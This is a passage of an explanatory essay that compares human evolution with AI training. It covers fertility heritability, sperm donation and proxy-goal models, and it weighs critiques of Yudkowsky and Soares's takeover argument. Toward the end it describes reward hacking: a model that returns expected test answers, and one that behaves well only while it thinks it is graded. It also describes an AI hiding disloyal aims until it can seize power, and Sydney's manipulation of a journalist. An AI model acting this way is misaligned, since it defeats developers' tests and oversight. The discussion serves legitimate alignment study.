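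Tekofsky's retraction doesn't rule out partial internalization. In the comments, she described a disorienting change during her first pregnancy, after which she felt like part of an "intergenerational organism" whose needs came before her own. She might well value the continuation of her family line for its own sake, even though she declined Soares's offer to die and be replaced by a perfect gene-spreader. One critic answered that a person who cared about inclusive fitness would already have felt a weaker form of the same concern for her cousins and their children. A sudden change at pregnancy looks more like a mother's love for her child. The critic is probably right about the change, though Tekofsky's concern for a whole bloodline is broader than love for one child.

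### What the small response means

Men might ignore donation because they don't want descendants at all, because two or three are enough, or because they want children only if they can raise them. These explanations make different predictions about childless men.

| What men want | Childless men who expect to remain so | Fathers of two |
|---|---|---|
| No descendants | Would donate only for other reasons, such as money or kindness | The same |
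| Two or three descendants, whoever raises them | Would be eager to donate | Would have little interest |
| Children to raise themselves | Would see donation as a poor substitute | Would have little interest |

Fathers behave as the last two explanations predict. The journalist David Plotz, who interviewed donors to a sperm bank that sought Nobel Prize winners, couldn't understand why they had bothered. He already had two children, which "seemed more than enough on most days." But we can't tell from his reaction whether he would have wanted to donate if he had been childless.

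Childless men are more informative. Many people who reach middle age without children once wanted them, so if men wanted just a few descendants, we would expect many childless men in their late thirties and early forties to donate sperm. Some of the Danish applicants were such men. The proportion of new donors in Britain who had no children also rose from 55% in 2005 to 82% in 2020, but this may largely reflect the growing number of overseas donors, who are typically in their twenties. The great majority of childless men never apply. Some don't think of it, and others keep hoping to have a family until they are too old to donate, usually at 45. But people who want a child to raise do go to fertility clinics, even though treatment is more expensive and more unpleasant than donating sperm.

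A rough calculation shows how weak a typical man's desire for unseen descendants must be. The Swedish estimate of the most that couples would pay for fertility treatment works out to about $42,000 per child. Suppose a man valued a genetic child he would never meet at 1% of that. Twenty-five such children would be worth about $10,500 to him, or roughly $200 for each weekly visit to donate over a year. Many men would find that attractive. If he cared about only the first two, they would be worth $840, and he might reasonably decide not to donate. So the low number of donors is compatible with men faintly wanting a few unseen descendants, but not with their wanting many and valuing each even a hundredth as much as a child to raise.

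## Whether selection is now strengthening the desire for children

The few men who donate sperm have more children than most other men. If their willingness to donate is partly inherited, the next generation will contain slightly more people who share it. The same reasoning applies on a much larger scale to couples who choose to have three children while their neighbors choose one.

Before reliable contraception, a wish for children, separate from the desire for sex, made little difference to how many a couple had. Now a couple who enjoy sex but have little wish for children can easily have none. We should therefore expect genes that strengthen this wish to become more common, which might bring human desires closer to selection's objective.

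### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders predict how much a trait will change in one generation with a short formula:

*R* = *h*²*S*

*R* is the response, the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. *S*, the selection differential, is the trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus the average for their whole generation. The heritability, *h*², is the proportion of the variation between people that comes from genetic differences (strictly, from genetic effects that add together).

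Suppose four women have 0, 2, 2 and 4 children. The average and the variance are both 2. Of the eight children, four have a mother of four and four have a mother of two, so the average child's mother had three children. The selection differential is 3 − 2 = 1. For family size, this differential always equals the variance divided by the average. If the heritability is 0.2, the response to selection is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the next generation will average 2.2 children, provided that fathers follow the same pattern and nothing else changes. At that pace, a population averaging 1.6 children per woman would pass the replacement level of about 2.1 in three generations.

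Real families vary less than these four. The table applies the formula to British and Dutch women studied in *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf, Stulp and colleagues, 2015) and to a tiny group of Polish schoolteachers described in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* (Henneberg and Rühli, 2026).

| Women | Average children | Variance | Selection differential | Predicted rise if heritability is 0.1 | Predicted rise if heritability is 0.3 |
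|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four in the example | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| British women aged 45 or over | 2.07 | 1.46 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Dutch women aged 45 or over | 2.25 | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 31 Polish schoolteachers, 1978 | 2.65 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Even with the higher heritability, selection would need about five generations to add one child to the average British or Dutch family. Selection can have very little effect where nearly everyone has two or three children, as the schoolteachers did, because family size varies so little.

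### How heritable family size is

Selection tends to remove genetic variation in traits that affect reproduction, because the most successful variants displace the others. The heritability of family size might therefore be close to zero, and *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reports that it apparently was before birth rates fell. But a new environment can make existing genetic differences affect family size for the first time. A gene that slightly weakened the desire for children may have had no effect on the family size of a farmer's wife in 1800 but a large effect on that of a descendant who could take the pill.

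Studies of twins support this explanation. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins have more similar family sizes, genes are probably part of the reason. In *Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?*, Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen (1999) examined Danish twins born in 1870–1910 and 1953–64. Genetic differences accounted for 30–50% of the variation in family size among women born in the 1880s or after 1955, but for much less in earlier cohorts and those in between. Because genes had the most influence where people deliberately controlled births and had fairly equal opportunities, they proposed that genes act mainly on motives and behavior.

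Rodgers, Kohler and colleagues (2001), in *Behavior genetic modeling of human fertility*, tested this by asking Danish twins when they had first tried for a pregnancy. The age at first attempt depends less on biological luck than the number of children does. According to Mills and Tropf (2015), in *The Biodemography of Fertility*, its heritability was 0.52 for women and 0.35 for men, compared with about 0.3 for the number of children.

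Twin studies leave out only children, for example, and the tendency to have fraternal twins is partly inherited. Tropf and colleagues avoided these problems by using DNA from 6,758 mostly unrelated women and checking whether those with more similar genes had more similar family sizes. Common genetic variants explained about 10% of the variation, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. This method misses the effects of many rarer variants, so heritability in these populations is probably between 10% and 30%.

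*Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that in France, a woman's family size was linked to that of her childhood family twice as strongly for women born in the late 1920s as for those born in the 1960s. Henneberg and Rühli argue that birth control has reduced the heritability of family size to near zero, because couples now decide on economic grounds how many children to have. That would follow only if genes had no influence on these decisions, and the Danish twin data are good evidence that they do. Their argument is more convincing for the physical ability to conceive, which matters less when most couples stop at two children.

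The heritability of the desire for children indicates only how quickly selection could now change it, not whether people already have an evolved desire. If everyone had inherited an equally strong desire, genes would explain none of the differences between people, and heritability would be zero.

### Will birth rates recover?

Collins and Page added the breeder's equation to the United Nations' population projections. The UN had assumed that after a country's birth rate falls, it fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page instead let the rate rise through selection, assuming a heritability of 0.3. Their median projection for the end of the century was 2.21 children per woman worldwide (the UN's was 1.82) and 2.46 in Europe (the UN's was 1.83). They also assumed that the variance in family size equals the average, which fixes the selection differential at 1. The differential was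 about 0.7 among the British and Dutch women, so the predicted rise is probably too fast even if the heritability is right.

In *Fertility is going to go up*, Collins (2013) described work with Oliver Richards proposing that a recent rise in rich countries' birth rates was the start of a broad recovery. Instead, the number of children that young Americans had or planned fell by about half a child between 2012 and 2023. That is a much larger change than the formula predicts for a whole generation, and in the opposite direction. This decline doesn't refute the genetics, because selection has had less than a generation to act since 2013. Collins and Page acknowledge that their projection assumes no new shocks or lifestyles that reduce births, an assumption that has failed so far.

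*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models such lifestyles. People in the model inherit a preference for a small or large family from their parents but also copy how others live. At the start, as *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* explains, 80% would prefer a small family, but they have large ones because there is nobody to copy. Once a few people adopt a small-family lifestyle, it spreads quickly and births fall. The minority who prefer large families then have more children than the rest, pass on the preference, and eventually become the majority. In a second version, new small-family lifestyles keep appearing, which delays this recovery indefinitely.

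The inheritance in this model can be entirely cultural. The Marginal Revolution post *The fertility asymptote?* (2026) describes a model by Sebastian Galiani and Raul Sosa in which the growth of religious communities can also be entirely cultural. In their simulations, groups that have many children and keep most of them in the group become a large enough share of the world's population to make it grow, even if births remain below replacement in every country.

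Whether births recover depends heavily on how many of their children large-family groups keep. Suppose women in such a group average three children, or 1.5 daughters, but only 60% of the daughters adopt their mothers' way of life. Each woman is then replaced by 0.9 women like herself, and the group shrinks by a tenth per generation. If everyone else averages 1.4 children and never joins the group, the group's share will still rise, from 10% of women to 11.5% in one generation and eventually to 25%. Even then, the whole population will be shrinking by a tenth per generation. Parents and children can therefore resemble each other closely without any recovery in births. Births also cannot recover if even the groups with the largest families fall below replacement, and birth rates have been falling in many of them.

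This is a strong objection to the claim that populations must start growing again, but it matters less to what people will want, because a desire for children could become more common even in a shrinking population. The example shows, however, that leakage between generations can limit the change, in this case to a quarter of the population.

### Genes for wanting children, and other genes

A rise in family size need not come from a stronger wish for children. The breeder's equation can be extended to a trait that selection changes only because it goes along with another one:

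change in desired number of children = *r* × *g*₁ × *g*₂ / *m*

Here *g*₁ is the standard deviation of the genetic influences on how many children people want, *g*₂ is the same for how many they have, and *m* is the average number they have. The genetic correlation, *r*, is 1 if the same genes affect both in exactly the same way and 0 if the two sets of influences are unrelated.

Suppose the number of children people want has a standard deviation of 1, the number they have has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and both have a heritability of 0.3. These values are invented but plausible, and they give a *g*₁ of about 0.55 and a *g*₂ of about 0.66. The number of children people have then rises by about 0.22 per generation whatever *r* is. The number they want rises by 0.18 if *r* is 1, by 0.05 if it is 0.3, and not at all if it is 0.

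Nobody has a good estimate of *r*. Mills and Tropf report that only about 10% of the genetic variation in the Danish twins' number of children was linked to their age at first attempt, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. But that age measures when people want a child, not how many they want. They also describe an American study by Miller and colleagues in which genes affected how many children people had partly through how many they wanted. So the desire for children explains some of the genetic influence, but clearly not all of it.

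Searches of the whole genome have mostly found influences on family size other than the desire for children. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* summarizes a 2016 analysis of 343,072 people by Barban and colleagues, which found three regions linked to the number of children. People whose genes predicted more children also tended to have less education. *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection* (2023) linked 43 regions to family size or childlessness in data on 785,604 people. The traits involved include the timing of puberty, sex hormones, endometriosis and the age at menopause. However, these searches find the largest effects first, so they could easily miss a desire that depended on thousands of tiny ones.

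Some genes affect whether people find a partner. The Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Evolutionary pressures on genes associated with childlessness* reports that, in a study of more than 340,000 people in Britain, men with the most damaging genetic variants had 0.26 fewer children on average. The researchers found no link to infertility, but these men were less likely to live with a partner. Selection against such variants would raise births slightly without making anyone want children more.

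*Individual and Environmental Predictors of Age of First Intercourse* cites research in which less conscientious people had more children, perhaps because they were less careful with contraception, although the evidence on personality is mixed. Tropf and colleagues found that genes associated with an earlier first birth were also associated with having more children, but a woman may have her first baby early because she badly wants one or because she had an accident. As better contraception makes births depend less on carefulness, selection should gradually act more on how much people want children.

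Religion is harder to classify. *Determinants of fertility intentions in a low-fertility region of Central Europe* reports that Poles whose religion influenced their family decisions wanted 2.25 children on average, compared with 1.75 for those whose religion did not. If genes made some people more receptive to religion, those genes could spread wherever faiths encouraged large families. Believers might sincerely want children for their own sake, but they would have inherited the receptiveness rather than that desire. If their church began to praise small families, the same genes could lead to fewer births. Receptiveness to religion would therefore be a new proxy, no closer to the objective than the desire for sex.

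### A snapshot after a distribution shift

The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, two or three generations ago. At the rates in the table, selection has had time to add perhaps half a child to the average family, and probably much less to the number people want. The data from surveys, clinics and sperm banks over the last few decades therefore come from people whom selection shaped almost entirely before births became a choice. These people are in the same position as the maze agent when it first encounters a blue door.

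Even if people today care only moderately about descendants, this makes it harder to conclude that selection could never make them care more. Similarly, an AI system's behavior after its circumstances change doesn't show what further training would do. But what people may want in a thousand years doesn't change what they want now, or the fact that selection first produced people who could have sex without having children and often chose to.

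More selection may well make people want children more strongly and take longer to feel that they have enough. That would remove two of the main differences between the present desire and the objective. But people would probably still want children rather than copies of their genes, because hardly anyone wants such copies now. Someone who wants to raise five children will also have about as many as someone who wants five carriers of their genes. The two behave differently only when they consider adoption, donors or a sister's children, which affect too few births for selection to favor one much over the other.

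Circumstances will probably change before we can find out. Collins and Page mention robotics, new reproductive medicine and virtual reality as things that could change birth rates again. If such changes keep coming, every generation will live soon after one, and narrow motives will gain in some generations and lose in others. A dislike of the pill, for example, raises births only until something replaces the pill. A desire for children as such would keep its advantage under most conditions, so a long series of changes might favor it over narrower motives. But with a genetic correlation of 0.3, the number of children people want would take about five centuries to rise by one.

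## The argument from evolution to AI, premise by premise

Writers who use human evolution to predict how AI will turn out mostly follow the same four steps:

1. Natural selection optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not value inclusive genetic fitness.
3. Training an AI system is similar to natural selection in the ways that matter.
4. So a trained AI system will not value what its training selected for.

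Step 4 can be a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that a selection process *can* produce a mind whose goals differ from what the process selects for. One example proves it, and even *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a forum post that rejects nearly everything else in the argument, accepts it. The strong claim is that we should expect this to happen with AI, perhaps with near certainty. A single example can't establish that unless evolution and AI training are very similar, and what exactly happened to humans also matters.

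The first premise is the least problematic. Selection has no aims, and inclusive fitness only approximates what it favors, but the argument just requires a process that rewards behavior regardless of the goal behind it.

### The version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The best-known recent version of the argument is in chapter 4 of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book argues that if anyone uses current methods to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, it will kill everyone. *IABIED Book Review*, a forum post that summarizes the book and its critics, retells the chapter's story of two aliens who try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One alien expects humans to care only about fitness, and so to eat only what nourishes them and have sex only to conceive. The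 other expects them to have various drives that went along with fitness, such as a taste for good food and love of family, and to keep valuing these things even after they understand fitness. The second alien turns out to be right, as humans invent contraception and sucralose, a sweetener without calories.

The book then describes Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose developers train it to delight users so that they keep paying. Training gives Mink some goal that delighted users partly satisfy, much as berries partly satisfy our taste for sweetness. When Mink becomes powerful, it looks for an equivalent of sucralose. The book suggests that this might be conversations made of strings of words that no user ever typed and that mean nothing to people. Mink's training didn't rule this out, because the possibility never came up.

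In a simpler example from the book's online supplement, an AI trained to paint a barn red might come to like red barns, but it might instead like bright colors, approving looks or moving its arm smoothly. Any of these would get the barn painted. Another page, *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, makes the same distinction between an AI that deeply wants to be helpful and one with "weirder and more complex drives" that merely line up with helpfulness in ordinary conditions. Both are helpful most of the time, so they can be distinguished only in unusual situations, and the authors find how AI systems have behaved in them worrying.

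Evolution is only the first part of the book's case. Yudkowsky and Soares use "complications" for the odd effects of training on what a system wants. They argue that some complications are hard to notice or fix, and that others appear only after an AI has reflected for a long time, changed itself or built new AIs. They write that if developers could see all the complications early and fix them easily, everyone would die only if a *fool* built the AI. So the human example has to support only the claim that training and wants have a complicated relationship. The book needs other support for its claim that developers won't find and fix the problems.

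### What partial internalization does to the second premise

"Humans do not value fitness" could mean that people don't maximize it or that they give it no weight at all. People clearly don't maximize it, since very few men donate sperm. Yudkowsky and Soares also hold something close to the stronger claim, that people give it no weight. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* quotes a passage where they write that most people care about things like friendship, family and children, and maybe about passing on some of their traits, but not about genes specifically.

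The post replies that passing on your traits *is* spreading your genes. Biologists use the word "gene" both for a unit of inheritance and for a stretch of DNA, and selection acts on the unit of inheritance. If it favored DNA molecules as such, we would expect animals to keep many spare copies of their genome in each cell, since this would take few resources. But they keep no more than they need, and human red blood cells even discard their nuclei. On this view, a woman who wants children who take after her wants what selection favors, even if she has never heard of DNA.

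This is a fair correction, but the post takes it too far. It says that most people want a future with many people like themselves in body and mind, and that this amounts to wanting their genes to spread. Humans are so alike, though, that their neighbors' children would satisfy this wish almost as well as their own. But selection favored people who had more surviving children than their neighbors.

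The human evidence supports a more moderate premise. Most people want to raise a few children of their own, prefer to be genetically related to them, and weigh both wishes against many others. People who care about the genetic link for its own sake have partly internalized the outer objective; for the rest, children are a close proxy for it. If AI training worked the same way, an AI system would probably value something close to what its training selected for, up to a point and alongside other things.

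That is very different from Mink, but it doesn't rule out a goal like Mink's. People who want children also like sucralose and use contraception. An AI system could likewise have some drives that closely match what its developers trained it for and others that match only in familiar conditions.

### Soares's separate claims

Soares had already considered how much it would help if an AI partly shared our values in "Humans aren't fitness maximizers", where he separated several claims that people often conflate. The first, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that humans don't literally maximize fitness. The second is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness in the way that human values include fitness. He also believes that AIs won't, by default, cooperatively share much of the universe with us, but he leaves defending that claim for later.

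The second claim lets Soares accept that people love their children and often badly want to have them. He argues that the best option by any standard tends to be an extreme one, and that two standards that rank ordinary options similarly can rank extreme ones very differently. A powerful AI would have extreme options, and he imagines one inventing the equivalent of condoms for goodness, so that it can get what it values out of the stars without producing any real fun. If people objected, it wouldn't care, just as couples don't stop using contraception when they learn what selection favored.

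We can test the second claim with a calculation, which shows that two standards can disagree at the extremes without much harm, but that a new kind of option can be disastrous.

### When a good proxy is good enough

Suppose an agent has a million options, each with a score on the objective and a score on a proxy. Both scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The agent takes the option with the highest proxy score.

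The highest of a million such scores is about 4.86 on average. An option's expected score on the objective is 0.9 times its proxy score, so the agent's choice will score about

0.9 × 4.86 ≈ 4.4

on the objective. An agent that cared only about the objective would get 4.86, so the proxy preserves about 90% of the attainable gain. Adding more options of the same kind doesn't change this percentage. With a correlation of 0.5, half the gain would remain.

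If we add one new option that scores 10 on the proxy and 0 on the objective, the agent takes it and the whole gain disappears. Contraception was an option of this kind. Nobody could have predicted the loss by studying the original million options, because the correlation among those is 0.9.

Soares's claim depends on the second case. In the first, the agent chose the most extreme of a million options and still lost only a tenth of the gain. The future will be poor only if the proxy and the objective diverge much more among the options the proxy scores highest than they do elsewhere. This can also happen without a new invention if the proxy is occasionally wrong by a huge amount, because the highest-scoring options will then mostly be ones it has greatly overrated.

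There is good reason to expect that AI systems will gain new options. One defender of the book points out that people today have far more choices than our ancestors did, and far more ability to change their surroundings. An AI system that went from answering questions to running its own factories would experience a similar change. It would be surprising if none of its many new options satisfied its drives better than the behavior its developers intended.

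Partial internalization offers some protection, because the agent also cares about the objective itself. Suppose it gives the objective a weight of *w* and picks the option with the highest value of

proxy + *w* × objective

The best of the original options is then worth about 4.86 × √(1 + 1.8*w* + *w*²). The agent will decline the new option if this is more than the new option's proxy score.

| Proxy score of the new option | Weight on the objective needed to decline it |
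|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 3.2 |

An agent that declines keeps more than 90% of the attainable gain, and one that accepts keeps none. A modest concern for the objective is therefore enough to resist a slightly better substitute but not a vastly better one. This supports Soares's position if a powerful AI could keep inventing better substitutes.

But the agent in this example chooses only once, and people can choose differently at different times. A couple can use contraception for fifteen years, stop for long enough to have two children, and get most of what they want from both. An AI that controlled enormous resources could divide them in a similar way. If it cared even slightly about human beings for their own sake, it might leave us a planet, which would be a very small part of what it controlled.

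Even if an AI has many values, dividing resources helps us only if it cares about people, or about something that can't exist without them. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page of the supplement, contains a parable by Soares in which an AI fills galaxies with puppet shows that satisfy drives it picked up in training. Before this happens, an engineer says that the AI probably won't be monomaniacal. A colleague replies that humans would seem monomaniacal to a being that wanted only titanium cubes, since we would never spend a spare galaxy on making them.

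The phrase "in the way that human values include fitness" covers two very different possibilities. An AI might care about people as most of us care about having children, which is a limited but real desire, and then people could do fairly well. Or it might have a drive related to human welfare only as sexual desire is related to reproduction, and then people could end up with nothing. Humans have both kinds of desire, so their example doesn't tell us which to expect from an AI.

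Even the better possibility might not satisfy Soares, because he compares the future with the best use of all the resources in the universe. If an AI left humanity one planet and used everything else for something worthless, he would call that a terrible waste, while people mainly worried about extinction would be relieved. Some of the disagreement about the second claim is about which of these standards to use.

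### How AI training differs from evolution

The third premise has drawn the most criticism. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human desires diverged from fitness because evolution works on two levels. Selection slightly adjusts the genes in each generation. Each brain then learns for a lifetime, making about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years if it makes two per second. When the person dies, everything the brain has learned is lost except what culture passes on. Selection never corrects a brain while it is learning the wrong thing. The genes set up a reward system that does not include fitness, and the brain learns from those rewards.

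Developers don't usually train AI this way. They use gradient descent, which calculates which small changes to a network's internal numbers would improve its score and then makes them. The network it adjusts is the same one that will later do the work. Pope concludes that the human example provides no evidence about AI. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers still have to worry about fires, he argues, but they can't learn anything about that risk from this carmaker.

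Pope also rejects the idea that modern life is a distribution shift for humans in the usual sense. People who grow up in a city learn from the city, so they are more like a fresh training run in a new environment than a mind trained on the savanna and then moved. This argument is convincing for anything people learn, such as how many children a normal family has, but less convincing for contraception. Many women who had grown up without the pill took it soon after it went on sale. The pleasures of sex and sweetness also come largely from genes, which hardly changed between the two environments.

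Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain and AI safety, made a related argument in a post that *IABIED Book Review* summarizes. Evolution searched for a good learning algorithm, and brains then ran it. In AI, Byrnes expects engineers to do the searching themselves, because people invented most of the successful algorithms so far and the algorithms are often simple enough for people to design. An automated search would also be extremely expensive, since testing each candidate can require a whole training run. If he is right, the counterpart of natural selection is a team of engineers, who can think ahead and change their minds.

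Selection also has less precise control than gradient descent, which can adjust every connection in a network. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in an essay criticizing the book, point out that the genome contains very little information compared with the brain, and nothing that a person learns during life. Selection can therefore shape motives only coarsely. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* goes further, arguing that no genome could reliably make adults want something as abstract as genetic fitness, whatever their surroundings. If the task was impossible, evolution's failure at it is almost no evidence about a different process that works directly on the finished mind.

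Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including many descriptions of kindness, honesty and what people want from one another. They therefore have the relevant concepts, whereas our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness. But a model could still understand what people want without having the same goals.

All these differences make the human result more encouraging for AI. If selection had such crude tools and still produced people who want children of their own, a process with finer control might do at least as well. Pope doesn't draw this conclusion, because he describes human values and fitness as almost totally misaligned and thinks two-level optimization easily explains the misalignment. But his explanation fits the desire for sex much better than the desire for children, which is closer to fitness than we would expect from a process with so little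 control over what people learn.

### Replies about the third premise

Some writers think gradient descent is more like evolution than these critics allow. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, notes that under a few assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness, the direction in which fitness rises fastest. The breeder's equation has this form, since it predicts a larger change in traits that make more difference to reproduction. Gradient descent calculates the direction exactly, while selection finds it through many organisms, some of which fail. Buckman therefore sees gradient descent as just a far more efficient way to do what selection does.

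That similarity is compatible with Pope's objection, which is about what the two processes adjust. Selection and gradient descent may improve a score in the same way, but selection changes the instructions for building a brain, while gradient descent changes the "brain" itself.

*IABIED Book Review* instead replies that a common way of training chatbots does have two levels. Developers first collect people's judgments about which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict them. They then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. The reward model resembles the reward system that our genes build, and the chatbot's training resembles a lifetime of learning. The comparison is reasonable, but the reward model learns from people's opinions of actual answers, so it is much more closely connected to what developers want than a taste for sugar is to having grandchildren.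 Developers can also replace the reward model within weeks if it rewards the wrong thing.

Comparing AI training to a lifetime of learning instead of to evolution doesn't remove the problem either. People don't simply want whatever their brains' reward systems respond to. Many refuse to try heroin because they expect to enjoy it so much that they would stop caring about their families and their work. So there is one gap between fitness and what the brain rewards, and another between what the brain rewards and what a person ends up valuing. An AI system could have a gap like the second, between its training score and its goals, even if it has none like the first.

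The most important reply is that finer control doesn't help when two goals receive the same score, as wanting doors and wanting red things did in the maze. Natural selection and gradient descent share this weakness, which is enough for the third premise to support the weak conclusion. The strong conclusion also requires that developers can't arrange training so that the wrong goals score worse. Natural selection is no guide to whether they can, because no one arranged its conditions to do that.

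### MacAskill's review and the answers to it

That last point is central to the philosopher William MacAskill's review of the book, posted on X. He accepts evolution as a way to explain to a newcomer roughly how AI training works, or to show that a system won't automatically do what its training rewarded once conditions change. But he considers it a bad guide to how hard alignment is. He thinks the most basic difference is that evolution wasn't trying to produce creatures that would maximize fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas AI developers will be trying to do the equivalent.

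MacAskill lists several advantages that developers have:

- They can watch an AI system in a very wide range of situations, including ones that they design to make it fail.
- They can shape an individual mind throughout its training.
- They can partly inspect what is happening inside it.
- They can train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution strongly rewarded.

One defender of the book answered that MacAskill had left out most of its argument. On this reading, the human example shows only that a single training run has unpredictable effects on what a system wants, and the rest of the argument comes from later claims about complications that are hard to spot or fix. But MacAskill's list is about spotting and fixing complications, so it does address those claims. Another reader replied that the book never clearly distinguishes a single run from the whole development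 process or carefully explains what happens when developers examine the results and make adjustments.

A stronger answer is that developers can't test the situation that matters most, because nobody can give an AI the power to take over the world just to see what it would do. A ruler faces the same problem when he wants to know whether a general would rebel if given the whole army. Handing over one battalion at a time won't reveal much, because a sensible traitor would wait for the rest. Staging a fake opportunity to seize power won't work if the general sees through it.

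The general is a hard case because he already has disloyal aims and is hiding them. Developers may be able to find a proxy earlier, before a system can hide anything. An observer of Stone Age humans could have learned a good deal about their desires without inventing the pill, for example by noticing that couples had sex during pregnancy, when it couldn't lead to another child. Developers, unlike natural selection, can run thousands of these proxy-only tests, retrain the system and test it again.

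The book's defenders doubt that retraining reaches the cause. They say that companies mostly apply shallow patches that seem to work until they are put under pressure. For instance, a system might behave well in English but misbehave when a user switches to Portuguese. MIRI's side accepts that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked but thinks those tools won't be enough if companies rush to build superintelligence. The dispute here is about how well particular techniques work, and studying humans can't resolve it.

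### From unpredictable to almost certainly bad

*IABIED Book Review* uses a lottery to explain how the book's authors can be confident that training will turn out badly even if its results are unpredictable. You don't know which number will win, but you can be nearly certain that it won't be yours. Similarly, the authors think that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are good for humans, and that an AI whose goals we can't control will therefore almost certainly have bad ones.

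Critics answer that a similar argument would prove that machine learning can't work. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and almost all of them predict new points badly. Yet large neural networks regularly predict new points well, because training tends to find some of the solutions that fit the data much more easily than others, rather than picking among them at random.

The human evidence also counts against the lottery comparison. If selection had picked human goals at random from all those that led our ancestors to reproduce, it would be a remarkable coincidence that so many people still want children now that they can easily avoid having them. Selection seems to have favored goals that stayed close to fitness across a wide range of conditions, presumably because the ancestral world was varied enough that many other goals led to fewer offspring. This is a reason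 to think that some goals are much more likely than others in AI too, and that goals close to the target are among the likely ones, though it doesn't give us exact odds.

In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review, Collier objects that the book's conclusions don't seem to depend on how people build AI. Yudkowsky reached very similar conclusions in the 2000s, when he assumed that programmers would write AI systems by hand. The book now argues that we should expect alien goals because companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them. Collier replies that the most capable systems learn from human writing, and that when they have acted badly, their motives have been recognizable. One of the book's examples is Sydney, a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage and then behaved like a jealous lover.

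A human-like AI could still be dangerous, since jealousy and ambition are human traits. But these cases are poor evidence that an AI would have goals like Mink's. Collier also agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the techniques that curbed Sydney's behavior may not work on much more capable systems.

Other critics object to relying on analogies at all. Barnett and colleagues say that the book offers parables instead of evidence and that nobody could test its theory. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* uses war casualties as an example. Most wars kill or injure fewer than a million people, which helps us predict the casualties of the next war. But it would be absurd to rely on this fact for a war already under way, when we have reports of its casualties, even poor ones. According to the post, the comparison with evolution may have been reasonable in 2005, but we now have AI systems to study.

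This is a good reason to give experiments on AI systems more weight than human evolution wherever both are relevant. The human example still has some value, because nobody can yet experiment on a mind that has outgrown its makers' control, and humans are the only case we have of a product of selection that became able to understand the process and reshape its surroundings. It is weak evidence, since it is a single case that differs from AI in many ways. But current AI systems also differ from a superintelligence, and we don't know which difference matters more.

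### Reading the human example the other way

Several writers think the human example should make us more optimistic. People moved from small bands of hunter-gatherers to farms, cities and offices, and most of them still want to eat, stay alive, find a partner and have children. Cannell counts humanity as a great success for selection because there are so many of us. Since a process as crude as evolution produced desires that survived these changes, these writers see little reason to expect careful training to fail completely.

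One critic replied that fitness requires people both to survive and to have children. Humans now survive extremely well, since very few people in rich countries die before they are old enough to be parents. But they are getting worse at having children, which ought to be the easier of the two. The critic considers failure at one of two requirements a terrible result.

This reply is weaker than it seems, because birth rates can fall even if people still want children. About three quarters of young Americans still have or plan to have children. But the optimists can't count every change since the Stone Age as a separate test of that desire, because until reliable contraception became widely available, even people who wanted only sex would have kept reproducing. Since then, the desire for children has partly persisted, though it has weakened noticeably in the last fifteen years.

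A similar result would also be less comforting with AI. A person who wants to stay alive keeps their genes alive too, so ordinary selfishness still serves part of selection's objective. An AI that wanted to keep running would not keep any humans alive by doing so, and it might even see them as a threat. Human survival would depend much more on whether the AI had internalized a concern for people.

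The other reason is that people vary. When a quarter of young adults don't want children, the rest can still have enough children to keep the population going. But a company may run millions of copies of the same AI model, and if that model lacks concern for people, all the copies probably lack it. Selection has been moderately successful if three quarters of humans have a desire it favors, but a three-in-four chance that a powerful AI would care about us would be frighteningly low.

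## Whether trained AI systems come to value their reward

Natural selection has no intentions, so the question about humans involved only what selection favored and what people want. With AI, the question also involves what the developers intended. Suppose a company trains a model to write computer programs. The company wants programs that work, but it can't check each one by hand, so an automatic grader runs tests and gives a high score if they all pass. The model may end up wanting to write working programs, to pass tests, or to do something else that usually leads to both.

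The outer objective here is the score. A model that internalized it would be reward-seeking, which means it would pursue a high score for its own sake. Developers don't want this, because tests are imperfect and a model that cares only about passing them may find ways to pass without solving the problem. It would be much better if the model cared about working programs and saw the tests as a way to check them, even though by the standard we applied to humans it would have learned only a proxy.

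Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, getting a high score by doing something the designers didn't intend. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, gives an example of each combination of the two in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026).

| | Doesn't think about the score | Works out what would score well |
|---|---|---|
| Does something unintended | A boat in a racing game spins in circles because this earns points | A model writes a program that just returns the answers the tests expect, because it predicts a high score |
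| Behaves as intended | A model simply solves the programming task | A model considers faking the answers but decides that a grader would probably notice |

A model that behaves well only because it expects a grader to notice is the hardest kind to recognize. It does what developers want until it thinks nobody is grading or the grader is easy to fool.

### Two influential results from 2022

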